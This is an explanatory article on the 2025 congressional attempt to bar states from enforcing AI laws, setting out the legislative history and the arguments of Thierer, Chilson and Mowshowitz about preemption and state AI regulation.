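# Zvi Mowshowitz and the backers of the 2025 federal moratorium on state AI laws

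## What the moratorium said and how the Senate removed it

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on artificial intelligence for ten years. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter *Don't Worry About the Vase*, opposed the measure. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended it. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* traces the idea to a blog post Thierer wrote in May 2024. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the libertarian Abundance Institute and a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, was among the measure's loudest supporters. The policy writer Dean Ball argued that federal law should override state AI laws only if it replaces them with rules of its own. They were arguing about who should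 write the rules for AI, and whether Congress should override the states' rules before writing its own.

The measure soon became known as the moratorium. It would have paused the enforcement of state AI laws without restricting AI development. Congress can do this because the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution ranks federal law above state law. Lawyers call the overriding of state law by federal law preemption. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) class the moratorium as express preemption because its text specified which state laws could not be enforced. When Congress preempts state laws, it often puts a national rule in their place, as it did for food labels in 1990, but the moratorium included no federal replacement.

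Putting the moratorium in a budget bill lowered the number of votes it needed. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, the tactic of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate. Under budget reconciliation, a special procedure for tax and spending bills, a simple majority is enough. But the Byrd rule keeps provisions without a real budgetary purpose out of such bills. The moratorium risked failing two of the rule's six tests, which exclude provisions that change neither federal spending nor revenue and provisions whose budgetary effect is merely incidental to another aim. A senator must raise the objection, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises the chamber on procedure, gives an opinion. If the objection succeeds, the provision is removed unless 60 senators vote to waive the rule, according to the *Summary of the Byrd Rule*.

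### The House text

Tech Policy Press (2025) reports that the House Energy and Commerce Committee released its first draft on 11 May. Two days later the committee began a markup, a session for amending the bill, which lasted more than 26 hours. Democrats moved to strike the moratorium and lost 29 to 24, according to Center for American Progress Action's *Almost Every House Republican Voted To Block State and Local Governments' Ability*. The full House passed the whole bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, 215 to 214 on 22 May. Shortly before that vote, the drafters limited the moratorium to AI in interstate commerce and exempted state laws that carry criminal penalties, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association.

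Section 43201(c), in the U.S. Congress text of the bill as passed, provided that for ten years "no State or political subdivision thereof may enforce" any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The bill defined automated decision systems broadly, to include any process based on machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics whose score or recommendation materially influences a human decision. A formula for ranking job applicants could qualify.

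Under the moratorium's exceptions, states could still enforce laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI or to speed up the permits and zoning decisions needed for its adoption. They could also enforce generally applicable laws, which do not single out AI, such as those on fraud, civil rights or consumer protection, as long as these treated AI the same as other systems doing a comparable job. Fees had to be reasonable, based on cost and equal for AI and its non-AI counterparts. Criminal provisions stayed in force.

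An "and" joins the first three of these conditions, so on a strict reading a law had to meet all three to be exempt, and hardly any consumer protection law is mainly meant to promote AI. Frazier and Thierer treat the conditions as separate exceptions, which is probably what the drafters meant. People disagreed to the end about which state laws the moratorium would have blocked.

The same section gave the Department of Commerce $500 million to replace old federal computer systems with commercial AI. Supporters pointed to this money when critics asked what a ban on state laws had to do with the budget.

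### The Senate rewrite

Senate Republicans doubted that answer would satisfy the parliamentarian. On 5 June the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas, published a version that worked through federal grants. Roll Call (2025) reported that it added $500 million for AI infrastructure to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme (BEAD) and made the money available only to states that paused their AI rules. BEAD is a $42.5 billion federal fund for bringing internet access to places that lack it. A condition on a federal grant is much easier to defend as a budget matter than a flat prohibition. The law professor Gabriel Weil nonetheless called the new money a "fig leaf" in an interview for Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*, and expected the parliamentarian to rule against the provision.

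The Senate parliamentarian let the moratorium through on 21 June. Obsolete quotes a lobbyist against the moratorium as saying that "shocking" was an understatement. Axios (2025) reported that the committee had by then renamed the moratorium a "temporary pause".

It was less clear how much money a state stood to lose. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group against the moratorium, told Axios that the condition covered the entire BEAD fund, not just the new $500 million. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text* described an optional programme in which participating states would keep their technology-neutral laws. The parliamentarian reopened the question on 26 June, and Obsolete reports that the drafters then narrowed the text so that a state risked its existing share only if it accepted some of the new money.

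Poorer and more rural states still had the most to lose. Montana and New York were due similar sums from BEAD, but by Obsolete's figures Montana's came to 22 percent of the state budget and New York's to 0.3 percent. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, found that the operative clause still read as a prohibition ("no eligible entity or political subdivision thereof" may enforce AI laws) and concluded that private parties could probably enforce the prohibition in court. A company facing a state AI law could then sue without waiting for the Department of Commerce to withhold a grant.

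### Supporters and opponents

The White House technology advisers David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed the moratorium. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025) describes it as the top priority of large technology companies including Microsoft and Meta. Lobbyists for Amazon and Google also pushed for it. But one technology lobbyist told Obsolete that the impulse had come less from these companies than from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which was more willing to ask for exactly what it wanted. The US Chamber of Commerce and the National Small Business Association also supported the moratorium, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* (2025).

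The backers' common complaint was about a "patchwork" of differing state AI laws that one company must obey at once. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said such a patchwork would be "a real mess". Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic, had some sympathy with the complaint but called the moratorium "far too blunt an instrument".

Senate Democrats, led by Maria Cantwell of Washington and Ed Markey of Massachusetts, were united against the moratorium. Forty state attorneys general from both parties also objected, as did 260 state lawmakers, half of them Republicans. On 27 June, seventeen Republican governors sent a letter opposing it, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (Axios, 2025) lists the states of the other sixteen. Some accounts loosely group the governors and attorneys general together as "dozens". Ron DeSantis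 of Florida criticised the moratorium but did not sign the letter.

Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri said the provision had "better be out" of the bill. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said she would vote against the whole bill if it came back to the House with the moratorium still in it, a serious threat because the House had passed the bill by one vote. Opponents outside Congress ranged from the Heritage Foundation on the right to the Center for American Progress on the left. The Markup also lists the Teamsters union, the NAACP and the National Association of Evangelicals as opponents.

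### The Blackburn–Cruz compromise

Republicans held 53 Senate seats, so four of them voting with every Democrat could remove the provision. Cruz most needed to win over Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, a leading Republican critic of the provision. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect musicians against AI clones of their voices, and she wanted that law and the states' child safety laws to survive.

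Communications Daily (2025) reported that Blackburn announced a deal with Cruz on the evening of Sunday 29 June. The deal cut the pause from ten years to five and named several kinds of law as generally applicable and therefore exempt, including laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material and rights of publicity, which cover the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. According to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*, Blackburn agreed partly because she thought the deal would help her Kids Online Safety Act get through Cruz's committee.

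A law on the list was exempt from the pause only if it put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. Within hours, Arnold and Bullock (2025) argued in *The AI Moratorium*, an analysis for the Institute for Law & AI, that the laws Blackburn had in mind would probably not qualify. The ELVIS Act is aimed almost entirely at AI, so nearly all of its burden falls on AI companies, and a court could easily find that disproportionate.

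Arnold and Bullock thought it unlikely that the test applied only to the common law, the last item on the list, as a defender might argue. The comma between the list and the test suggests that the test governs every item, and the common law, which judges develop case by case, is so general that it is the least likely item to burden AI in particular. The two also warned that the test could catch laws that had been safer under the earlier wording, such as those on data protection and facial recognition.

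The R Street Institute rejected this reading in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward*. It argued that the new wording only spelled out an existing exemption, and that the more likely abuse was that states would disguise AI regulation as generally applicable law. That prediction about states does not explain how a law written against AI voice clones would pass a proportionality test, and Blackburn's support depended on this point.

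On Monday advocacy groups took the analysis to the Senate leadership. A coalition of more than 130 organisations argued that the deal endangered the laws it was supposed to exempt. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* reproduces the coalition's statement. Steve Bannon, the former Trump strategist, and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office to try to change her mind.

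She withdrew late that day. In a statement quoted by the Center for American Progress (2025), she said the provision could let large technology companies continue to "exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She wanted Congress to pass the Kids Online Safety Act and a federal privacy law before it blocked the state laws. The shorter term did not resolve her objection because, in her view, the people those laws covered would still have no protection for five years.

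### The vote of 1 July

Cantwell and Markey had already filed an amendment to remove the provision. Blackburn now offered one that did the same, with Cantwell as co-sponsor. Inside Privacy, a blog of the law firm Covington, also lists Markey and the Republican Susan Collins of Maine as sponsors. Cruz saw that he had lost and endorsed Blackburn's amendment.

The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to 1 at 4:24 in the morning on 1 July, according to the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025). Cruz himself was among the 99, so the tally is a poor measure of how many senators disliked the idea. Thom Tillis, Republican of North Carolina, cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. Two days earlier he had announced that he would not seek re-election. The Daily Caller News Foundation quotes him as saying that this decision gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes".

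Senators were voting only on whether to strike the AI section. The bill itself passed without the moratorium shortly after noon, by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Tillis voted against the bill too, as did Collins and Rand Paul of Kentucky. The House accepted the Senate's version by 218 votes to 214 on 3 July, and President Trump signed it the next day.

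## The case for the moratorium: Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson

### The learning period

Thierer proposed a pause a year before the House voted for one. He first set out the idea in a blog post, and six days later, on 4 June 2024, he presented it to Congress's Joint Economic Committee (Thierer 2024). He called it a learning period, a fixed time during which lawmakers would hold off on new rules aimed at AI and watch how the technology developed. He did not write the House provision, but he praised it as "an ambitious approach", according to an extract in R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*.

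He gave a fuller account in *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, his April 2025 comments to a House working group on data privacy. The pause was his second choice. Ideally, he wrote, Congress would preempt every state rule that obstructed trade in AI. But deciding which rules those were would be legally difficult, and he doubted that members could agree on a federal framework. A pause would let Congress act before settling either question. It would also give small firms and open-source developers room to grow, and policymakers time to find out which problems needed regulation. Older laws would still apply to AI in the meantime.

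Thierer wanted to limit new federal rules as well as state ones, but the House text restrained only the states. He also wrote mainly about blocking new rules, although he wanted the pause to cover a Colorado law passed in 2024. The House text stopped states from enforcing existing AI laws as well as new ones. Some supporters missed this, including Will Rinehart, who wrote in AEI's *Two Cheers for the AI Moratorium!* (2025) that the provision simply stopped states from creating new AI-only rules.

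### The patchwork argument

Thierer's case begins with the Constitution, which gives Congress power over commerce between the states. AI companies sell the same systems across the country. In *Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (2025), given to a House subcommittee that September, he added that these systems become more effective and valuable as more people use them. Rules that divide the national market would therefore do more damage to AI than to a local trade.

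Thierer then pointed to the number of AI bills introduced in state legislatures, which he put at 743 for all of 2024 and more than 900 for the first three months of 2025. The count had passed 1,000 by May, when he warned in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws* of the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, later counted the bills again and disputed the figure. Most bills also never become law. Yiqin Fu and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, cite a New York University count of 107 AI laws passed in 2024, many on narrow subjects such as sexual deepfakes and political advertising. In *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (2025), they call the threat of conflicting rules for model developers plausible but unrealised. Thierer could accept that description, since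 he wanted Congress to act before the laws piled up.

He argued that small firms would suffer most. In May he asked a House subcommittee to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room or garage who wants to build an AI application and faces hundreds of differing definitions, duties and liability threats. The bills defined "developer", "deployer" and even "artificial intelligence" differently, so a start-up would need legal advice before it knew which laws applied to it. A large company can spread that cost over millions of customers. Rinehart cited privacy law as a warning. Nineteen states had passed privacy laws since California did so in 2018, and an executive at a major technology company had told him that the company could defend its conduct legally but might never be "technically compliant".

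Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier disagreed in Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*. They wrote that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs already cope with local rules, and that the big AI companies already comply with stricter European ones. That is a good answer for Google or OpenAI but a weaker one for the founder in the dorm room, though a state can exempt small firms without help from Congress.

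In the same May appearance, published as *Testimony, Hearing on “AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership”*, Thierer warned of a "Sacramento Effect". He took the phrase from the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of companies to follow European Union rules outside Europe. A company that sells one product nationwide will often build it to satisfy the strictest large state. Other states then lose the chance to try a lighter rule, and he concluded that the old ideal of states as laboratories, each testing its own policy, no longer works.

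This argument partly conflicts with the previous one. If every company builds to California's standard, it faces one demanding rule rather than fifty conflicting ones. The two complaints can both hold if they concern different duties. For example, a company might adopt the strictest safety test everywhere and still have to send a different notice in each state. But if one state is overbearing, that is a reason to override that state's law, and the moratorium went much further.

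Thierer's last argument was about competition with China. He credited America's lead in digital technology to the light rules of the 1990s, and pointed to an American digital economy with more than $4 trillion of gross output in 2022. Europe, he said, had regulated its own technology sector into decline, and if the states copied it, the United States would lose ground to China just as the race was starting. This argument depends mostly on the comparison with Europe, which is loose because Europe's technology companies also had less venture capital and a home market divided by language.

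### The precedent of 1998

Thierer modelled the learning period on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped state and local governments from imposing "multiple and discriminatory taxes" on online commerce and internet access. He also cited a 2004 law that held back federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight. The spaceflight law supports the idea of waiting to regulate, but it restrained federal regulators, so it is a weak precedent for overriding the states. The 1998 act is a closer precedent because Congress blocked state taxes without replacing them with a federal one.

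One objection to the comparison, published in AI Frontiers, is that the 1998 act began as a three-year ban on a narrow kind of tax, whereas the moratorium covered the regulation of a whole sector. A state that cannot levy a tax loses revenue, but if it cannot enforce a safety rule, the people the rule protected may have no other remedy. Congress also made the act permanent in 2016, which weakens the case for using it as a model for a temporary pause.

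Fu and Phillips-Robins looked at how Congress had handled new technologies over the past century, from aircraft to genetically modified food, and found that it does not typically preempt state law without a federal replacement. They observe that legislators often learn which state powers they need to preempt by writing the federal rule. The moratorium's drafters skipped that work, which may be one reason nobody could agree on its scope. Fu and Phillips-Robins also cite a Supreme Court holding that Congress may not bar states from legislating in a field unless it also creates a federal scheme that regulates private actors. On that reading, the House's flat ban was open to challenge in court.

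Their history includes something close to what the backers wanted. In 1978 Congress cut back its own regulation of airlines and barred the states from regulating fares, routes and services. But a federal agency had been responsible for air safety since 1958, and it remained so. The word "typically" allows for exceptions, such as the 1998 act. That act shows that Congress can block state action without replacing it, but it is weak support for doing so across an entire industry.

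Rinehart had a different reply to the objection that there was no federal replacement. He argued that as long as states are passing laws, members of Congress can point to them and avoid hard decisions, and that a moratorium would increase the pressure on Congress by removing that excuse. He thought five years would be long enough and ten too long.

The history in the Carnegie study suggests the opposite. Car makers resisted national emissions standards while only California had its own limits, then asked for them once New York and Pennsylvania began considering limits too. Food manufacturers lobbied for a national labelling law when many states threatened to write their own. In both cases, industry went to Congress because it faced the prospect of many state laws. A ten-year moratorium would have removed that prospect and, with it, much of AI companies' reason to accept federal rules.

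### Chilson on rules that cross state lines

Chilson argued that federalism lets states experiment as long as the effects stay within their borders. "Once the fumes escape the hood, it's no longer an experiment," he told Jack Nicastro of the libertarian magazine *Reason* (*Strangling AI, One State at a Time*, 2025). His example was the rules on automated decisions that the California Privacy Protection Agency was writing. He said they would force companies across the country to re-engineer their products.

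The principle is attractive but hard to apply. Kevin Frazier, who wrote with Thierer in support of the moratorium, concedes in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* (2025) that the Supreme Court has given little clear guidance on how far a state's laws may reach beyond its borders. In a digital economy, nearly every state law has some effect elsewhere. California's limits on car exhaust also affected other states, yet when Congress overrode state emissions rules in 1967, it let California seek a waiver to keep its own.

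The moratorium also did not distinguish laws with large effects outside the state from laws with small ones. A 2019 Illinois law requires employers to tell job applicants when AI will assess their video interviews and to get their consent. Its effects are mostly limited to Illinois, but the moratorium would probably have blocked it too.

### Whether the moratorium gave AI companies immunity

In May 2025 the advocacy group Demand Progress organised a letter against the moratorium. More than 140 organisations signed it, including universities and labour unions, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Both Sides Are Right and Wrong About a Moratorium*. They warned that AI companies could cause great harm without facing any consequences. Chilson replied in a thread on 20 May that the moratorium would not give AI companies immunity, because generally applicable laws would still bind them. Thierer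 listed the laws he expected to survive, including those on deceptive practices, civil rights and defective products. He quoted the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which had advised in 2024 that the state's existing laws covered AI.

California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including where it came from and whether any of it is under copyright. The state could not have enforced this requirement under the moratorium. Its attorney general could still have sued a company that falsely advertised that it trained its model only on licensed works, because ordinary consumer-protection law forbids any business from deceiving customers. But the state could not have used that law against a company that simply published nothing about its training data, because the company would have made no false claim.

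Chilson was right about immunity, and the signatories overstated their case. But general laws mostly let a state act after someone has lied or caused harm. Many AI-specific laws impose duties before that point, and the moratorium would have suspended these duties.

### Which state laws would have fallen

Iskandar Haykel, an opponent of the moratorium, made the most detailed attempt to sort the laws. In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation on 6 June 2025, Haykel rated sixteen state laws by how likely the House and Senate texts were to void them. Haykel expected the Senate's funding condition to have much the same effect as the House's ban.

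| Haykel's rating | State laws |
|---|---|
| Likely | Colorado's AI Act; California's AB 2013 and its law on labelling AI-generated content; Illinois's laws on AI in employment and in video interviews; Utah's AI disclosure law |
| Possible | Texas's data privacy law; Maine's limits on official use of facial recognition; New York, Connecticut and Utah laws on children's use of social media; Wisconsin's law on AI in political advertising; Virginia's law on deepfakes; Tennessee's ELVIS Act |
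| Unlikely | California and New Hampshire rules on state agencies' own use of AI |

The largest group consists of laws that the moratorium might or might not cover. Texas's privacy law lets residents opt out of automated profiling, which the provision's broad definition of automated decision systems could cover. The same definition could cover the recommendation feeds that New York restricts for children. Haykel did not think the drafters were targeting such laws, but saw nothing in the wording to exclude them. Wisconsin could argue that it regulates what AI produces rather than AI itself. The ELVIS Act's status depended on whether a court looked only at the 2024 amendment, which concerns AI, or at the whole Tennessee statute it amended.

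Thierer maintained that the moratorium would leave general privacy rules alone. In a guide for readers, he and Frazier described the provision as covering laws that specifically target AI. But the bill's wording was broader, and only the exception for "generally applicable" laws narrowed it. Courts had hardly interpreted that phrase. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (December 2025) reported no case that shed much light on its meaning for AI, and predicted that the question would stay open for years. Haykel's ratings are an opponent's predictions, but the backers' assurances were no better supported.

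### Colorado's AI Act

The backers usually cited Colorado's law as their example of a bad state law. Governor Jared Polis signed it, as SB 24-205, in May 2024. It required developers and users of "high-risk" AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination and to assess the risks in advance. It applied where AI was a "substantial factor" in a "consequential decision", such as one about a job or a loan. Chilson mocked its definitions, under which calculators and spellcheckers did not count as AI unless they became a substantial factor in such a decision. Thierer, Dean Ball and the free-speech advocate Greg Lukianoff compared the law to the European Union's AI Act in *How state AI regulations threaten innovation, free speech, and knowledge creation*, an R Street Institute article that also listed similar bills in six other states.

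The example was stronger because Polis himself warned, when he signed the law, that it would create a "complex compliance regime", and because he endorsed the federal moratorium in May 2025.

Fu and Phillips-Robins agreed that Colorado's law was a significant expansion of regulation, since it placed duties on developers before anyone had used their systems. But they doubted that it justified action by Congress. They cited as precedent Vermont's 2014 law requiring labels on genetically modified food, which Congress overrode in 2016. About half the states had considered similar proposals, experts broadly agreed that such food posed no additional risk, and many people believed that prominent labels would confuse consumers. Colorado's law also had critics, but other states were not following it. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill, and Texas cut its own bill down to a much lighter law.

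Colorado never put the act into practice. Legislators postponed it to 30 June 2026. Elon Musk's company xAI then challenged it in federal court, and the state attorney general agreed not to enforce it while the court considered the case. On 14 May 2026 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which had passed the state Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026).

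The new law drops the duty of care and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). A company must instead tell people when software materially influences an important decision about them. If the decision goes against them, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days, and they can ask for a human to reconsider. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Sequeira reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (2026) that a federal proposal was still citing the old law that July.

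Both sides can cite this outcome as support. Colorado's legislature judged the first law unworkable, much as Thierer and Chilson had, and corrected the mistake without Congress. Industry pressure and the xAI suit helped prompt the correction, so the state did not act on experience alone.

Businesses are also unhappy with the replacement. The US Chamber of Commerce, which had backed the moratorium, objected in October 2026 that the final rules would arrive shortly before the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The attorney general had promised to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw (2026), writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, replied that such a promise is not binding.

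The new law also gives the backers a better example of a patchwork than the bill counts did. The California rules that Chilson complained about take effect on the same day, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares the two in *A view from DC*. When an employer's software ranks job applicants, California's rules do not apply if the recruiter understands the ranking, weighs other information and has the authority to overrule it. Colorado's law still applies if the ranking affected the outcome. California also exempts businesses that have less than about $28 million in annual revenue and do not deal heavily in personal data. Colorado has no exemption for size, so a start-up that is exempt in California would still owe a rejected applicant in Denver an explanation.

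## Mowshowitz's case against the moratorium

Mowshowitz worries most that AI systems smarter than people will cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. He wrote about the moratorium repeatedly in his newsletter's weekly round-ups, usually in harsh terms. In *AI #120* (2025), he called imposing it "an act of lunacy".

He does not favour regulation in general. In *AI #117* (2025) he suggested that if Congress could propose blocking every state AI law, it could equally block state laws that restrict the electricity supply. He would also support banning occupational licensing for lawyers and accountants. He pointed out in *AI #123* (2025) that the moratorium would have left such licensing in place. A state could still have kept AI out of accountancy by requiring a licensed human to do the work.

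Mowshowitz mostly answered arguments without saying who held them. He mentioned neither Thierer nor Chilson in his remarks on the moratorium in *AI #117* and *AI #120*. He named Chilson on 1 July, but only to discuss what the Senate vote meant. He came closest to replying directly to Thierer when he wrote about the R Street Institute.

### His reply to R Street

In *AI #119* (2025) Mowshowitz wrote that R Street clearly had a side, but that its technical analysis of the moratorium seemed sound. On 1 July he called the analysis "actually solid". He very probably meant the guide by Frazier and Thierer, which R Street updated on 3 June, the same week as *AI #119*.

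The guide advised states to write technology-neutral laws. Instead of passing a law against AI discrimination in lending, for example, a state could strengthen its general discrimination law for all automated lending decisions. Mowshowitz replied that this would push states to write worse laws in the hope that they would then write fewer of them. He called that "a hell of a bet" even for someone who wants fewer laws.

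He did not explain why the laws would be worse. One likely reason is that a law that has to cover every technology also burdens businesses that cause no problem. Another is that some of the dangers he cares about have no equivalent outside AI. For example, a state that feared a model could help someone make a biological weapon would have no comparable non-AI product to include in its rule.

The guide's example, a lending law that covers software but not human loan officers, might not have survived either. The House text restricted state rules on automated decision systems as well as on AI, and such a law arguably singles those systems out. Technology-neutral drafting works better for older wrongs such as fraud, because the law can forbid the conduct whatever tool someone uses.

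### Whether Congress would act

Mowshowitz doubted that Congress would pass meaningful AI rules, and cited Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search engine DuckDuckGo, as the latest person to say so. If they were right, the moratorium would stop the only legislatures writing such rules. Mowshowitz thought Blackburn worried about the wrong dangers, but he agreed with her that if Congress cannot regulate AI, it should not prevent states from doing so.

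Data privacy is the obvious precedent. For years companies asked Congress to replace the states' privacy laws with a single national standard, but every attempt failed, according to MultiState's *Congress' Plan to Break Up the Patchwork of State AI Laws*. Congress passed no such law despite pressure from state laws and support from much of industry.

The backers had already allowed for this. IAPP's *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules* cites an op-ed in which Frazier and Thierer proposed a learning period in case Congress could not agree on its own framework. In an email quoted in R Street Institute's *State AI laws would be banned under clause buried in House budget*, Thierer said the moratorium would give innovators "breathing space" while state lawmakers considered how to use the laws they had. Federal agencies would also have kept their powers. Frazier and Thierer quoted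 Lina Khan, Federal Trade Commission chair under President Biden, as saying there was no AI exemption from existing law.

Mowshowitz went too far when he described the moratorium as leaving AI with no rules, since a bank that used AI to discriminate would still have broken the law. He was nearly right about frontier developers, though. No federal law required them to test a model for dangerous abilities before release or to publish what they found, and the moratorium would have stopped states from requiring either. Suing afterwards may be enough for a wrongly refused loan, but it is no use against the kind of catastrophe Mowshowitz fears.

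His prediction about Congress has held up fairly well. In *AI #143* (November 2025), he reported that the White House was again trying to block state AI laws without a substantive federal framework. By June 2026, a draft federal bill combined outside audits of AI companies with a three-year override of state AI laws, but Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* doubted its chances.

### Ten years of AI progress

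Mowshowitz also objected to the length of the ban. In *AI #120* he said it was unreasonable to put off state AI laws until there might be no states left to pass them. He quoted the podcaster Joe Rogan, who expected that "in ten years we have a God". When Cruz and Blackburn agreed to shorten the ban to five years, Mowshowitz thought it was more likely to end in time, but he still opposed it.

One reason to take the objection seriously was how fast AI was improving. METR, an AI evaluation group, estimates the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete in about half of its attempts. In May 2025 Thomas Kwa of METR put the figure for software tasks at about an hour and a half, doubling every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, it would reach about 570 hours, or fourteen weeks of full-time work, in five years and more than a century of full-time work in ten.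 A trend extended that far isn't reliable, but it gives an idea of how much could change before the ban ended.

Some forecasts became more cautious in the week of the Senate vote. METR found that Anthropic's newest model, Claude Opus 4, could handle 80-minute tasks, slightly shorter than the 90-minute tasks OpenAI's older o3 could handle. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put his median date for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can, at 2036. The House's ban would have ended in 2035, but a median of 2036 still implies a nearly even chance of such AI arriving while the ban was in force, so Mowshowitz's objection does not depend on the most aggressive forecasts.

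The backers' best answer is that Congress could have changed the policy at any time. Frazier and Thierer noted that the moratorium would not have stopped Congress from passing federal AI laws during the ten years. But the Senate could have imposed the ban with a simple majority through budget reconciliation, while lifting it would normally have taken 60 votes.

Mowshowitz thought delay would produce worse rules, although the moratorium's backers could also argue that fast progress was a reason to wait, because rules written in 2025 might soon be out of date. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had told a House committee that there was only a short time to pass a sensible federal law before an accident or misuse provoked a bad one. In *AI #123*, Mowshowitz agreed that the risk was real and predicted that the debate would get worse each year and be worst just after a disaster, whereas Thierer's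 learning period assumes that legislators will use the delay to learn.

### Dario Amodei's op-ed

Amodei made a milder version of the case in the *New York Times* on 5 June 2025 (date from Edwards 2025, *In 10 years, all bets are off*). He wrote that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that ten years was too far ahead to predict. He wanted Congress and the White House to create a federal transparency standard for AI companies instead of the moratorium. He said that Anthropic tested its models and let outside researchers examine them, but that no law required this and another company could choose not to.

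Mowshowitz was grateful for the op-ed but thought it asked for "the least you can do". It asked Congress to require basic transparency and not to block the states while doing nothing itself. The transparency requirement would only oblige every frontier developer to do what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already doing voluntarily. It would be a small burden on those three and would prevent any of them from quietly stopping. Mowshowitz accepted that reasonable people could disagree about SB 1047, a stricter California bill on the safety of the largest models, which the governor vetoed in 2024, but he did not think they could reasonably oppose basic transparency.

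Mowshowitz also thought the op-ed understated what Amodei believed. Amodei has warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Mowshowitz wrote that nobody who held that view and meant to express it would have written such a mild article. He read the op-ed as a conciliatory gesture toward people who wanted no regulation.

Some readers doubted Amodei's motives. The most popular comment on the *Times* website said he could safely ask for regulation because he knew none was coming. Steven Adler replied that Congress could test this by passing some regulation. Many also suspect that a leading company wants rules its smaller rivals cannot afford. In *AI #120* Mowshowitz dismissed the grander versions of this charge as divorced from reality. The simple version still deserves an answer, because a rule that copies what the leaders already do costs them less than it costs a newcomer.

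Amodei answered this argument in August 2026, saying that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempted companies with low revenue or spending, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). A transparency rule with such an exemption would not affect the dorm-room founder Thierer had described to Congress.

### Waiting until a state law does harm

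The moratorium would have suspended laws already in force, and Mowshowitz argued that this undermined the case for urgency. If Congress can override a state law after it has passed, it can wait until one causes trouble. It could also override one type of AI law at a time, whenever it had a federal replacement ready. Mowshowitz was asking Congress to treat state laws the way Thierer wanted legislators to treat AI, by watching before intervening.

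Companies would have to pay to comply with those laws in the meantime. Frazier and Thierer cited two bills then pending in New York and Illinois, each with its own reporting requirements and outside audits. A small lab would have to pay its lawyers and auditors before Congress had held a hearing, and would not get the money back if Congress later overrode the law.

This argument also conflicts with Mowshowitz's first one. If Congress rarely acts on AI, companies cannot count on it to override a bad state law. He could reply that overriding one law is easier than writing a national code, and that Congress did override Vermont's food-labelling law in 2016, within a month of it taking effect. But the moratorium's backers put it in a budget bill because they lacked 60 Senate votes, and a narrower override would also need 60 votes.

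State laws passed since then partly support each side. In May 2026 Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* described SB 315, a state bill that applies only to the largest developers and is stricter than earlier AI safety laws. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, which suggests they did not expect it to burden them much. On the other hand, waiting has made preemption harder to negotiate. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that supported the bill, said safety advocates would not accept a weak federal deal and had "a stronger hand to play" now that state laws were stronger.

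### Adler's recount of the 1,000 bills

How much harm waiting would do depends partly on how many AI laws the states would pass. The backers cited more than 1,000 bills, which made a very large number seem likely. Adler reviewed the bills and other people's analyses of them, and *AI #123* quotes his findings. About 40 percent of the bills were not really about AI. Of the rest, about 90 percent placed no specific requirement on AI developers, and some helped the industry. About 80 percent of proposed state bills never become law.

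The first two percentages leave 60 of the 1,000 bills. Adler's own estimate was lower, as he would be surprised if more than about 40 a year mattered for frontier AI development. Mowshowitz then applied the 80 percent failure rate to the 40 and got eight laws a year. Starting from 60 would give twelve. Either number is a small fraction of 1,000, but Mowshowitz added that eight laws could still add up, and that even one could matter a great deal.

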